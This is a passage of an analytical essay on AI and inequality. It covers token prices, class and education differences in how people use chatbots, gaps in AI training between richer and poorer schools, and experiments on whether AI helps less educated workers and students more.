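Some workers pay for AI themselves. In the British data, 16% of people in office-based roles had a personal subscription, compared with 2.5% of nurses and midwives. Nurses are not among Britain's lowest-paid workers, so the difference probably has more to do with their work than their income. Nikhil Datta, one of the researchers, thinks people buy these tools partly for their jobs. If so, an office worker whose employer doesn't provide AI pays $240 a year for something that office workers at other firms get free.

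### Will falling prices close the "token divide"?

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, warns in *The AI revolution threatens a 'token divide'* that falling prices alone will not close an emerging gap in access to intelligence. His prediction is plausible if extra tokens keep improving results on hard tasks and richer users respond to lower prices by buying more tokens.

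Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, a standard test of AI ability, falls about 13-fold a year. Some abilities get cheaper much faster than others. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold drop, whereas a rate of 13-fold a year would have produced a drop of about 47-fold over 18 months.

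With a fall of 13-fold a year, it is possible to calculate how long someone with a smaller budget has to wait for the same result. If one person spends *R* times as much as another, the delay is:

delay in years = ln(*R*) / ln(13)

Someone who spends $20 a month is about 11 months behind someone who spends $200, and about 20 months behind an Uber employee at the $1,500 cap. If a provider spent $1 a month on each free user, those users would be about two years behind the $200 subscriber.

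As long as relative spending stays the same, this delay never shrinks, however cheap AI becomes, so Wheeler is right in that sense. But two years is short compared with the delays for earlier technologies, and the people behind still get something much better every year. The calculation also assumes that providers pass on their savings and that the price of using AI for real work falls as quickly as the price of answering test questions. Neither is certain. LeBlanc describes the present as the cheapest time to use these services and wonders whether providers will raise prices later.

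Last year's best AI model costs far less now than it did then, but the price of the best model available has not fallen in the same way. OpenAI has added a $500 plan above its $200 one, and Anthropic now charges $20 subscribers extra for its best model. Someone who always wants the newest model may pay more every year.

Companies' total spending on AI has risen even as tokens have become cheaper. Fortune compares this to the Jevons paradox, named after the economist who noticed in the 1860s that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. If the price of a token falls 13-fold and a company uses 20 times as many, its bill rises 54%. A household that keeps paying $20 gets 13 times as many tokens, but falls further behind the company.

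Open-weight models limit what providers can charge for older capabilities. Their developers publish the trained model for anyone to download, so many companies can run it and compete on price. The best open-weight models are some months behind the leading closed models. Amazon's Ergo, released in December 2026, passed 65% of the tasks on the company's coding test at a tenth of the cost of Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026).

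Few poor households own a computer that could run such a model, so they benefit mainly when someone else, such as a school or a charity, runs it and offers a cheap or free service. For many purposes 65% at a tenth of the price is the better deal, but the saving doesn't help a person who needs a task that only the more expensive model can do.

Some of the most capable AI models are not for sale. Axios reported in November 2026, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff are debating whether to keep future ones for internal use only. Neither free users nor $500 subscribers can use these models. Withholding them might therefore narrow the gap between rich and poor customers but widen the gap between AI companies and everyone else.

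Employees of AI companies already use AI much more than customers do. Epoch AI's *AI adoption and use* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently been doubling about every month. Few customers could afford to increase their spending at that rate. Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* (2026) adds that frontier users have earlier access and hundreds of hours of practice, which a price cut doesn't give to anyone else.

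How much harm a delay does depends on the task. Once a free chatbot can explain a diagnosis well enough, a patient who uses it loses nothing if richer patients have a better model. The gap matters more when two people use AI against each other. In Tech Policy Press, an advocate of publicly funded tokens imagines a restaurant owner in Laredo, Texas, whose landlord's lawyer uses AI to draft an eviction notice while she has only a free chatbot that times out. ChatGPT no longer limits free text chats, so she could now keep using it, but the lawyer would still have the better model.

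## Skill, schooling and how people use AI

Two people on the same chatbot plan can get very different results. Suppose both receive a letter saying their housing benefit will fall next month. One types "why benefit cut" and accepts the general answer. The other uploads the letter, adds that her working hours changed in May, and asks which rule the council has applied. She looks up the rule on the government's website, notices that the dates don't match, and asks the chatbot what an appeal would need.

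The second person chose a task that chatbots do well, gave the necessary context, checked the answer and followed up. People can be good at one of these skills and bad at another. A programmer may write excellent instructions but never check a medical answer, and a retired teacher may spot a false claim at once but not know that she can upload a letter.

### How researchers measure skill

The most direct way to measure skill is to give people tasks and score the results, as Hargittai did for web search in 2002. Recent studies that compare chatbot users by class rely on weaker evidence, such as self-ratings, training and the wording of people's requests.

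In their Italian survey, Savoldi and colleagues asked people to rate their agreement with six statements about their own competence, from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). Chatbot users averaged 0.42 for recognising errors, 0.23 for feeling prepared to use the technology, and −0.03 for telling AI text from human text. Non-users averaged below zero on all six statements.

Among users of the same age and sex with the same training, graduates rated their skill no higher than non-graduates did, and people in the higher socioeconomic bracket rated theirs no higher than those in the lower one. Class may make little difference to skill among people who already use chatbots. But self-ratings depend on confidence and on whom people compare themselves with, and someone who never notices a chatbot's mistakes has no reason to rate themselves low. About 40% of users said they had noticed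 errors or bias in a chatbot's answers, and another 24% weren't sure. A few described errors in legal and tax matters, including references to articles of law that don't exist.

### What people of different classes type

For *The AI Gap*, Bassignana, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2025) surveyed 1,000 native English speakers in the United States and Britain through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They also asked each person for the last ten prompts (questions or requests) they had typed into a chatbot, and collected 6,482 prompts in total.

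Participants reported their class by placing themselves on a ten-rung ladder, with the most privileged at the top. Rungs 1 to 3 counted as lower class, 4 to 7 as middle and 8 to 10 as upper. This measures how people see their own position, so a teacher whose friends are all lawyers might choose rung 3, while another on the same salary in a poor town might choose rung 7.

People in the upper group used chatbots more often. The middle and upper groups used them more for work, study, writing, coding and data analysis, while the lower group used them more for entertainment, general conversation and general knowledge. Bassignana and colleagues call the association between class and frequency of use strong, but their chi-squared test only shows that it is unlikely to be due to chance. The size of an association between three classes and some other answer can be measured with Cramér's *V*, which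 runs from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect):

*V* = √(χ² / 2*N*)

Cramér's *V* is 0.18 (χ² = 67.79, n = 997), a modest association. It is only about 0.1 for tasks and for settings such as work or entertainment.

The groups often asked about the same subjects, but their circumstances differed. On money, people in the lower group asked how to reduce debt, while people in the upper group asked how long to invest. On work, one person wanted a cover letter for a restaurant job and another wanted strategies for leading a team. None of this shows a difference in skill, since asking how to get out of debt is sensible.

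The wording of the prompts differed less than the subjects did:

| | Lower | Middle | Upper | Statistically clear? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average words per prompt | 27.0 | 22.3 | 18.4 | Yes, between lower and upper |
| Concreteness of words, from 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete) | 2.66 | 2.63 | 2.57 | Yes, between upper and the others |
| Prompts with greetings or thanks | 6.3% | 5.1% | 4.3% | No |
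| Prompts with jargon | 3.3% | 4.2% | 4.9% | No |

The paper's abstract links lower status to saying "hello" and "thank you" to chatbots, although the paper's own test found no significant difference. In the same paper, a simple program trained to guess a writer's class from the words in a prompt scored 39 out of 100, compared with 25 for always guessing the most common class, so the prompts differ only slightly by class.

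### Are short, abstract prompts better?

Bassignana and colleagues did not measure the quality of the answers, so their data can't show that upper-class users write better prompts. They suggest that people in the upper group need fewer words because they have larger vocabularies, but they found no significant difference between classes in the variety of vocabulary in the prompts. They also worry that people who write in concrete terms may get worse answers, which would happen only if models do better with abstract prompts.

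There is good reason to expect the opposite, because adding context makes a prompt longer. "How do I reduce my debt?" is short and fairly abstract, and will probably produce a list of general tips. This 25-word prompt is much more concrete: "I owe £2,000 on a card at 20% and £1,000 on one at 35%. I can pay £150 a month. Which should I clear first?" The chatbot can then advise the user to make the minimum payment on the first card and put the rest towards the second.

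A short prompt can also come from a skilled user in the middle of a long conversation. "Make it less formal" is four words long and works because the chatbot already has the draft. Counting words in single prompts makes people who follow up a lot look terse.

The differences in wording are also less certain than they would be if every prompt came from a different person, because each person gave about six or seven on average and one person's prompts tend to resemble each other. A better study would collect prompts from each class, run them all through the same model, and ask both their writers and experts whether the answers solved the problem.

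### Class and purpose in Italy

In the Italian survey, the odds of using chatbots were 1.7 times as high for people in the higher socioeconomic bracket as for people of the same age, sex, region and education in the lower one. Graduates' odds were also 1.7 times those of comparable non-graduates.

Savoldi and colleagues' detailed results suggest that class still has a consistent influence on how people use chatbots once they have started, although the researchers conclude that social factors lose their consistent influence at that point. They asked users how often they used chatbots for each of six purposes and scored the answers from 0 (never) to 3 (weekly). The table shows how much higher the average score was in the higher bracket than in the lower one, and among people with AI training than among those without, after adjusting for other characteristics. "Unclear" marks differences that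 could easily be due to chance.

| Purpose | Higher bracket over lower | Trained over untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up information | 0.24 | 0.00 (unclear) |
| Solving problems | 0.10 (unclear) | 0.10 (unclear) |
| Learning | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Creating content | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Finding ideas | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Leisure | −0.07 (unclear) | 0.07 (unclear) |

People in the higher bracket used chatbots more for four of the six purposes, and for learning the difference was about as large as the one for training. It is still small in absolute terms, since a difference of 0.27 is equivalent to 27 in every 100 users moving up one step, for example from monthly to weekly use. The middle bracket hardly differed from the lower one. Creating content was the only purpose for which graduates used chatbots more than non-graduates.

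Adjusting for training, self-rated competence and experience with other language software may hide part of the effect of class, as adjusting for telework did in the Census data.

The effect of training is uncertain because the survey counted online tutorials that people had found for themselves, and people who already want to use AI for learning are more likely to look for them.

### Why poorer countries show the opposite pattern

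Daepp and Slaughter compared countries and found almost the reverse of the British and American pattern. They studied 686,722 conversations that 54,841 people had with Microsoft's free Copilot chatbot between April and September 2024. They included up to 250 users from each country and left out anyone with fewer than five conversations. A language model summarised each user's conversations, then used that summary to sort each conversation into categories such as schooling, paid work and leisure.

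In poorer countries, more people used the chatbot mainly for schooling (a rank correlation of −0.64 with GDP per head) and fewer used it mainly for leisure (0.69). Use for paid work was also more common in poorer countries, though the link was weaker (−0.38). Daepp and Slaughter had expected, from research on the early internet, that disadvantaged people would use the chatbot more for distraction.

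The studies conflict less than they seem to, because Daepp and Slaughter compared countries while the others compared people. In a poor country, the few people who use AI may be mostly students and others with a good education. Suppose that 90% of users there are well off and devote 60% of their conversations to schooling, while the other 10% are poor and devote 40%. The average is 58%. Suppose also that in a rich country, half the users are well off and devote 35% to schooling, while the other half are poorer and devote 15%. The average there is 25%. Poorer users devote a smaller share of their conversations to schooling in both countries, but the poor country has a much higher average.

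Daepp and Slaughter suggest that students may have been the first to adopt AI in poorer countries, or that people there may need more help with schooling. They also note that workers in rich countries may have paid for other services, which would make leisure a larger share of the use on a free one.

The studies also define purposes differently. Savoldi and colleagues give a question about Hegel and Kant as an example of learning. Daepp and Slaughter would count it as schooling if it looked like homework, and as leisure if someone asked out of curiosity.

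The Italian study measured how often people used AI for each purpose, so a heavy user can score highly on all of them. Daepp and Slaughter looked at which purpose took up most of a person's conversations, so more of one means less of another. This difference could also explain why richer Italians looked up information more often, while general knowledge was more typical of the lower group in Britain and America.

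### Do chatbots give some people worse answers?

A chatbot could treat users unequally even if they were equally skilled. It might misunderstand non-standard English, or guess from someone's spelling that they have little education and give them a simpler answer. A simpler answer isn't necessarily worse, but it could leave out something important, such as a warning about a medicine.

To test whether a model's accuracy depends on the user's class, researchers have to hold the question constant, because people of different classes ask different questions in ordinary conversations. Researchers can write the same question in standard and non-standard English, or add a sentence about the user's education, and then compare how often the model gets it right.

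Bassignana and colleagues cite several 2024 studies that found language software performs differently depending on people's native language, race and social class. The study of class used dialogue from films and television shows, which is quite different from real requests for help. The study of race reported that models produced racist output when prompted in African American English, which is a serious fault but a different one from giving more wrong answers.

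Those studies predate the models people use in late 2026, so they don't settle whether current chatbots still have these problems. Newer models make fewer errors overall, but the remaining errors could fall more heavily on some users. Bassignana and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no benchmark measured how class differences affect these systems. They also noted that tasks more common among richer users, such as summarising and mathematics, tend to have answers a test can mark right or wrong. Developers may therefore find it easier to notice and fix failures in those tasks.

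Daepp and Slaughter report that 15 models averaged 64.6 on a test of knowledge and reasoning in languages of Europe and the Americas, 58.1 in those of Asia and Oceania, and 41.3 in the five African languages tested. People in Africa and Asia used English with the chatbot more often than the share of English speakers there would suggest.

Switching to English helps people get around a weak model only if they know English, which often depends on schooling. In Italy, 56.5% of graduate chatbot users used chatbots at least partly in English, compared with 38.2% of non-graduate users, and some users believed English gave more reliable answers. Better models can reduce the advantage of knowing English, as the Korean example suggests, so the 2024 pattern may already have weakened.

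### AI in richer and poorer schools

Schools could teach these skills to children who don't pick them up at home, but teachers in poorer schools have had less training. In the 2023–24 school year, the American research organisation RAND found that 25% of principals in the lowest-poverty schools said their school or district provided guidance on AI, compared with 13% in the highest-poverty schools. Education Week (2025) reports that by autumn 2024, 67% of low-poverty districts and 39% of high-poverty districts had trained teachers to use AI. RAND expected the gap to persist into autumn 2025, according to K-12 Dive.

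*Artificial advantage* (Latham and Montacute, 2025) reports a survey in England for the Sutton Trust, a social mobility charity. The survey covered more than 10,000 teachers, according to The Independent's *Private schools 'ahead of the game' on AI use*.

| What schools or districts had | Better-off group | Worse-off group | Point gap | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance on AI, US schools by poverty, 2023–24 | 25% | 13% | 12 | 2.2 |
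| AI training for teachers, US districts by poverty, autumn 2024 | 67% | 39% | 28 | 3.2 |
| Teachers with formal AI training, English private and state schools, 2025 | 45% | 21% | 24 | 3.1 |
| Teachers with formal AI training, English state schools with the richest and poorest intakes, 2025 | 26% | 18% | 8 | 1.6 |
| School-wide AI strategy for staff, English private and state schools, 2025 | 27% | 9% | 18 | 3.7 |

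Private schools teach only a small minority of English children, so for most families the relevant comparison is between state schools, where the gap in training is much smaller.

Figures on AI training for teachers depend on what counts as training. A district can say it trains teachers even if many of them never attend. According to another survey in Education Week (2025), half of American teachers had attended at least one session on AI by autumn 2025, up from 42% a year earlier and 13% in 2023, though one session may be little more than a demonstration.

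Figures on AI strategies are just as sensitive to wording. Hale (2026), in *New study claims just 2% of schools in England have AI strategies*, reports a far lower figure than either group of teachers gave in the Sutton Trust's survey. A teacher may regard a few agreed rules as a strategy, while a stricter count requires a formal document, so the gap does not show that schools abandoned their strategies within a year.

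The most recent large American survey, *AI Diffusion Gaps* (Campos and Singleton, 2026), finds a smaller gap by poverty. It covered 1,254 school principals between December 2025 and February 2026. By June 2025, teachers were using AI in 90% of schools, but only 64% of schools had provided any training. About 58% had no written policy on generative AI, and 76% had no contract for AI tutoring software.

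Campos and Singleton explain this with a simple model of what AI is worth to a school:

Value = *A* × (Λ + *B* − *C*)

AI spreads wherever schools can benefit from it without any organisation, as when a teacher uses it to draft a quiz in five minutes. Training, rules and tutoring tools add to that benefit, but a school invests in them only if the added benefit outweighs the money and staff time they require. Nearly all schools can therefore use AI, while only some support its use properly.

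An index of how far schools have integrated AI combines seven measures, including training, policies and tutoring tools. A school that was one standard deviation poorer, measured by such things as the share of pupils entitled to free or reduced-price lunches, scored 0.07 to 0.11 standard deviations lower, which is a small difference. If scores follow a bell curve, the average school in a group two standard deviations poorer than another would still outscore 41% to 44% of the richer group, compared with 50% if there were no gap.

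District size accounted for about a third of the gap. Large districts can write one policy and organise training for dozens of schools. Adding spending per pupil to the analysis explained little more. Principals who thought AI had improved learning scored much higher on the index, but they were not concentrated in richer schools, so persuading more principals would probably raise integration without closing the gap.

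A small school can get some of the advantages of size by sharing staff. Latham and Montacute describe Thistle Hill Academy, a state primary school in a deprived part of Kent, where 54% of pupils qualify for extra funding for disadvantaged children. It belongs to a group of eight schools that share an AI policy and a digital lead, who coordinates their AI work. The group checks each AI tool before any school uses it, and Thistle Hill introduces one tool a term. This is a single example chosen by a charity, but it shows that a school with many disadvantaged pupils can use AI carefully.

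American private schools scored 0.39 to 0.44 standard deviations below traditional public schools, the reverse of the English pattern. Many American private schools are small and religious, with no district to train their teachers, while English private schools tend to charge high fees. Campos and Singleton also suggest that private schools may have different priorities. Private schooling is therefore a poor proxy for wealth when comparing countries.

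### Does more AI in school mean more learning?

Less AI in a school is a disadvantage only if AI helps pupils learn. A quarter of the principals in the American survey believed it had already done so, and about 30% believed it had not. Principals of schools with higher integration scores were more optimistic about its effects. But the scores include how much principals use AI themselves and how much they expect their school to use it in future, so they partly measure the principals' enthusiasm.

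Latham and Montacute cite a trial in which science teachers who used ChatGPT with a guide spent 31% less time planning lessons. Pupils may benefit if teachers spend the saved time helping them, or if fewer overworked teachers quit, but shorter planning time isn't evidence that either happened or that pupils learned more.

Even technology that helps everyone can widen the gap. Latham and Montacute also cite a review by the Education Endowment Foundation, an English charity, which found that educational technology, including AI, had a positive effect on average but a smaller one for disadvantaged pupils. If a program adds four weeks of progress for most pupils and two for poorer ones, the gap grows by two weeks. A tool's design also matters, and researchers have run randomised trials comparing ordinary chatbots with versions that discourage copying.

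How much AI helps also depends on what pupils would have without it. For *Do Teachers Dream of GenAI Widening Educational (In)equality*, Xiao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 teachers, ten each in the United States, South Africa and Taiwan. Some South African teachers told pupils to use AI for explanations and practice questions because their schools had too few textbooks. One rural teacher said her pupils' exam answers had improved. She had no comparison group, but it is much easier for AI to replace a missing textbook than to improve on a good one. The same shortage may help explain why people in poorer countries used Copilot so heavily for schooling.

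Xiao and colleagues interviewed only teachers who already taught pupils about AI and were interested in inequality, so their study can't show how common such teaching is. Even these teachers described obstacles they couldn't remove alone, including poor equipment, too little training and social disapproval of AI.

Much of pupils' AI use takes place outside lessons. American principals estimated that 37% of their pupils used it for homework help and 35% for drafting essays, while 88% of the principals said it never or very rarely replaced teaching in class. Trained teachers can set rules for homework, but they can't ensure that a pupil has a laptop, a quiet room or a parent who notices when an essay isn't the child's own work.

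Latham and Montacute warn that richer children could end up with human tutors while poorer ones get AI tutors of unknown quality. If that happened, poorer children would appear to be ahead in a survey that counted only AI use.

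## Who gains when everyone has access

Counting who uses AI doesn't show who benefits from it, and comparing users with non-users is difficult because they also differ in their jobs and schooling. An experiment avoids this problem by giving AI to some participants at random. Any large difference in results between the two groups is then probably due to AI, and researchers can check whether it is bigger for people with more education or for people with less.

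### An experiment in Argentina

For *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues tested 1,174 Argentine adults aged 25 to 45 between September and November 2025. The 520 in the less educated group had finished secondary school but had completed less than half of any further course, while the other 654 had completed more than half. Everyone did the same kind of office task on a computer, and 562 participants, chosen at random, could use an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Participants earned up to about $18 in supermarket vouchers, depending on how well they did.

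In one version of the task, the boss of a burger delivery business wants to know why customers of the North branch complain about delays. He attaches a report comparing it with the South branch. Delivery takes about the same time at both, but the North kitchen needs 29 minutes to prepare an order and the South kitchen only 18. North employees have been in their jobs longer on average, which seems to rule out inexperience, but the North's two grill cooks have been in theirs for an average of only two weeks.

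Participants had to write an email explaining the problem and proposing a solution. The assistant had the report but not the boss's email, so participants had to tell it what the boss wanted to know.

Content counted for two-thirds of the overall score and writing for one-third. Cruces and colleagues measured the score in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely scores vary, and set the average of the less educated group without AI to zero.

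| | Less educated, no AI | More educated, no AI | Less educated, with AI | More educated, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score (standard deviations) | 0 | 0.548 | 1.242 | 1.382 |
| Found the cause of the problem | 49.5% | 64.7% | 84.1% | 88.1% |
| Minutes taken | 10.7 | 10.4 | 9.7 | 8.9 |
| Follow-up questions, without AI (standard deviations) | 0 | 0.300 | 0.171 | 0.371 |

AI improved the scores of both groups, by 1.242 standard deviations for the less educated and 0.834 for the more educated. This narrowed the gap between them by about three-quarters, from 0.548 standard deviations to 0.139. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the more educated group would outscore about 71% of the less educated group without AI, but only 56% when both groups use it. Less educated people with AI also did much better than more educated people without it.

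The three-quarters figure is imprecise, since the margin of error on the reduction runs from 0.17 to 0.65, or from about a third of the original gap to slightly more than all of it. The remaining gap may also be larger than measured because of the scoring scale. With AI, 21% of the more educated group and 13% of the less educated group scored at or near the maximum, which left the more educated group less room to improve.

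An AI model graded the emails and might have favoured AI writing. But two economics students graded a tenth of the emails without knowing who had used the assistant, and the correlation between their scores and the model's was above 0.9. Scores from other AI models showed a similar reduction in the gap.

The choice of task probably matters more. Cruces and colleagues designed their task to be hard for less educated people without AI, so that there would be a gap for AI to close. They mention a British study by Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia in which more educated people did no better than less educated people when neither group had AI. The Argentine result therefore applies to tasks where schooling gives people an advantage and AI can supply what less educated people lack.

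### After the assistant was gone

Everyone then answered a few questions about the same problem without AI. In one, the boss hasn't read the email and asks for a quick explanation before a meeting. The education gap on these questions was 0.300 standard deviations among people who had never had the assistant and 0.200 among those who had. Part of the gap therefore came back, though the 0.200 isn't strictly comparable with the earlier 0.139 because they come from different tests.

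The less educated group kept a gain of 0.171, and Cruces and colleagues conclude from this that participants didn't simply hand the work over to AI. But the gain came entirely from the boss's question, and people who had used AI did no better on the multiple-choice questions about details in the report. They could have answered the boss by remembering what the assistant had said a few minutes earlier, so the gain isn't evidence of a new skill. A better test would give people a new problem to solve on their own.

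People seem to have remembered more when they worked longer. Among people who asked for help with a large part of the task, those who finished quickly scored as well on the email as those who took longer. On the follow-up questions, the slower ones scored 0.73 and the quick ones 0.07. People chose their own pace, so the slower ones may simply have been more conscientious.

### How each group used the assistant

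In the chat logs, more and less educated users asked for similar amounts of help. Both groups sent about three messages on average and asked for help with about 61% of the task. But more educated users gave more detailed instructions, and 22% of them developed their request over several messages, compared with 14% of less educated users.

Less educated users were more likely to copy the assistant's text without adding anything (70% versus 60%). Cruces and colleagues suggest that this may explain part of the remaining gap in scores. Their results don't really support that, because people who copied everything scored at least as well as those who copied only part.

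Detailed instructions are a more plausible explanation, but their contribution is small. A user who scored one standard deviation higher on an index of such instructions scored 0.25 higher on the task. The two groups differed by 0.174 on that index, which would account for about 0.04 of the remaining 0.139 gap. In this experiment, at least, less educated people lost very little from differences in prompting skill compared with what they gained from having the assistant.

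### Earlier studies of people at work

Cruces and colleagues also review earlier studies, most of which found that AI helped weaker workers more. Noy and Zhang (2023) gave ChatGPT to some of a group of 444 college-educated professionals. It made them faster and improved the quality of their writing by about 0.45 standard deviations. People who had started out worse gained more.

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose employer gave them an AI assistant. The agents resolved 15% more problems an hour on average. Novices and less skilled agents resolved 30% to 34% more, while the most experienced hardly improved. Agents with two months' experience and the assistant did about as well as agents with more than six months' experience and no assistant (Leigh, 2026, *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital*). The assistant was trained on past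 conversations, including those of the firm's best workers, so it could pass their methods on to beginners.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On tasks that AI was good at, performance rose by about 43% among consultants whose initial performance was in the lower half and 17% among those in the upper half.

These three studies are weaker evidence about class than they might seem, because each compared people in similar jobs. Even the weakest consultant at Boston Consulting Group is presumably a well-paid graduate, and AI could bring every consultant up to the same standard without helping cleaners. The Argentine experiment is more relevant to class because it compared people with different levels of education.

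Other studies found that stronger users gained more. Otis and colleagues gave Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI assistant for business advice. On average it had no clear effect on revenue or profit, but businesses that had been doing well gained and those that had been doing badly lost. Roldan found that AI helped better debaters more than weaker ones in a university competition.

Results can conflict even within one occupation. Daniotti and colleagues used data on more than 160,000 software developers and found gains mainly among experienced developers, but Cui and colleagues, in field experiments with 4,867 developers, found larger gains among the less experienced. The experiments are better evidence about the effect of an employer providing an AI tool. Daniotti and colleagues observed developers who chose how to use AI, and experienced developers may have used it for different work than less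 experienced ones did.

### Why the results differ

Differences between tasks probably explain part of the conflict. In Argentina, the assistant had read the report, which contained everything needed to find the answer. A Kenyan shopkeeper who asks how to increase sales may get advice that sounds reasonable but is wrong for her local market, and she has to judge it herself.

*Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of AI materials in a university course, calls checking AI output a "judgement burden". It argues that stronger students are likely to gain most from AI when students do the checking themselves, because checking takes knowledge, time and confidence that weaker students have less of. If a tutor checks the material first, weaker students are likely to benefit too.

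A simple formula shows how the need for judgement can reverse who gains. Suppose a share *q* of an AI's suggestions is good. Following a good one is worth *g*, following a bad one costs *l*, and the user spots and rejects a share *d* of the bad ones. The average gain per suggestion is:

gain = *q* × *g* − (1 − *q*) × (1 − *d*) × *l*

Suppose a good suggestion is worth 10 points to a novice but only 5 to an expert, who would have thought of some of it anyway. Following a bad suggestion sets either of them back 20 points. The novice follows every suggestion, while the expert rejects three-quarters of the bad ones.

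| Share of suggestions that are good | Novice's gain | Expert's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | +1 |
| 90% | +7 | +4 |

With the less reliable AI, the expert gains and the novice loses, as in Kenya. With the more reliable one, both gain and the novice gains more, as in the call centre. The numbers are invented, so they show only that both sets of results could be right.

If this is the main explanation, better models should help weaker users most, because there will be fewer mistakes to catch. That would be good news, since the models in all these studies are far behind those of late 2026. But the pattern may not hold for every improvement. In Benzell and Myers's model, inequality can switch between rising and falling as AI improves, depending partly on whether people good at one part of a job are also good at the others. For example, AI that writes well helps a good analyst who writes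 badly. If AI later does the analysis too, the remaining work may be winning clients, where someone with an expensive education and the right contacts could be far ahead.

Cruces and colleagues likewise warn that their result belongs to one generation of AI and could weaken or reverse.

### When unequal use cancels the benefit

Most people in the Argentine experiment used the assistant when they had it: 81% of the less educated group and 86% of the more educated. In everyday life, use is much less equal. A group's average gain depends on both how many people use AI and how much each of them gains:

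average gain = share of the group that uses AI × gain per user

In the American Census survey, 41.9% of people with no college and 70.6% of those with a bachelor's degree reported AI use. Multiplying these rates by the Argentine gains gives an average gain of 0.419 × 1.242 = 0.52 for the less educated and 0.706 × 0.834 = 0.59 for the more educated. The performance gap would rise from 0.548 to about 0.62, even though less educated users gain about 50% more than more educated users.

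| Less educated people who use AI | More educated people who use AI | Gap in performance (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.55 |
| 41.9% | 70.6% | 0.62 |
| 47.4% | 70.6% | 0.55 |
| 70.6% | 70.6% | 0.26 |
| 100% | 100% | 0.14 |

AI widens the gap unless the less educated group's adoption rate is at least 67% (0.834 / 1.242) of the more educated group's. In the American figures it is 59%. An increase of 5.5 percentage points among people with no college would return the gap to its original size, but closing most of it would require the two groups to use AI at nearly equal rates.

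The effect also changes as AI spreads. The odds of using AI are about 3.3 times as high for the more educated of these two American groups. If that ratio stayed constant as AI spread, the performance gap would peak at about 0.68, when 21% of the less educated and 47% of the more educated used AI. The gap would return to its original size at 53% and 79%, and then fall below it. AI would therefore increase inequality first and reduce it later, even though its effect on each user stayed the same.

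These figures come from different populations, so they can't estimate the real gap in American productivity. The gains come from Argentine volunteers doing one task, while the adoption rates cover any use of AI in an American household. The education groups don't match exactly either.

The gains of 1.242 and 0.834 are from being offered the assistant, and some people who were offered it never used it. About 13% of those without it also seem to have used other AI secretly. Correcting for both raises the gains to roughly 1.77 and 1.17 per user. At American adoption rates, the gap would then be 0.63 and the threshold 66%, so the conclusion barely changes.

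New users may gain less than existing ones, because people with the most use for AI tend to adopt it first. A warehouse worker who rarely writes emails would gain little from an assistant that writes them well, even if it helped him a lot in an experiment.

### Do weaker students learn as much?

AI can improve someone's work without teaching them anything. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) tested learning directly with 211 undergraduates at Middlebury, a selective American college. The students had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. A randomly chosen half could use ChatGPT or other AI tools. All the students then took a test without AI, and nearly all took another a week later.

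Students without AI got 56.3% of the first test right, and access to AI added 7.2 percentage points (0.28 standard deviations). On a second test a week later, the gain was 3.9 points (0.21 standard deviations), though that estimate is less certain. Some of the first gain may come from cheating, because students who had used AI were more likely to break the rules during the first test, while nobody broke them during the second. Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating explains about a fifth of the first gain.

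The trial can't show whether weaker students gained as much as stronger ones. In March 2026, Contractor and Reyes wrote that the improvement was concentrated among students in the middle of the performance distribution. In their October version, they wrote more carefully that AI moved the middle of the distribution up and left the two ends largely unchanged. More students scored at least 60%, but these scores were measured after studying, so they don't show whether those students were strong or weak to begin with. Middlebury students who report admissions test scores average 1386 out of 1600 on the SAT, so even the weaker ones are strong by national standards.

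How students used AI seems to have mattered. Most used it to explain ideas, and they were still somewhat ahead a week later. The few who had AI do the writing for them handed in much better essays than students without AI, but had no advantage when they wrote on their own. Only seven students did this, so the result would be weak evidence by itself.

Similar patterns appear in other trials that Contractor and Reyes review. In Turkey, secondary pupils who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot later scored 0.19 standard deviations below pupils without AI. Pupils whose chatbot gave hints and withheld answers did about as well as those without AI. Structured use raised scores in two much poorer countries, by 0.24 standard deviations in English in Nigeria and 0.26 in mathematics in Sierra Leone. These two trials are encouraging for schools that lack teachers and books, though they don't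 show whether the poorest pupils in each school gained as much as the rest.

In *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education*, Yi, Xie and colleagues (2026) examined whether gains from AI differed by students' background. They randomly gave some of 318 students from high- and low-ranked universities in China access to GPT while learning Python or game theory, then tested everyone without it. Students from higher-ranked universities and those who already knew more tended to gain more from AI, but these differences were all small enough to be due to chance.

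Better-prepared students were more likely to try a problem before asking for help, or to question the answer they got. This behaviour explained 14% to 19% of the link between background and exam scores in game theory and about 31% in Python, so Yi and colleagues overstate the effect when they say that accounting for it "substantially weakens or eliminates" the link. The remaining link in Python was no longer statistically clear, which is unsurprising with only 54 students. Teaching everyone to use AI actively might therefore narrow the gap somewhat, but most of the advantage would probably remain.

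The most direct evidence on income comes from England. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) reports trials of Medly, an AI tutoring platform, in science for the GCSE exams that pupils take at about 16. Disadvantaged pupils, identified by their eligibility for extra funding, improved by 0.28 standard deviations, and other pupils by 0.35. The difference was 0.57 marks, with a margin of error from 2.25 marks in one direction to 3.39 in the other. Because the tutoring added only two or three marks, the trials can't rule out that one group gained far more than the other. They suggest, however, that disadvantaged pupils can benefit when a school provides the tool.

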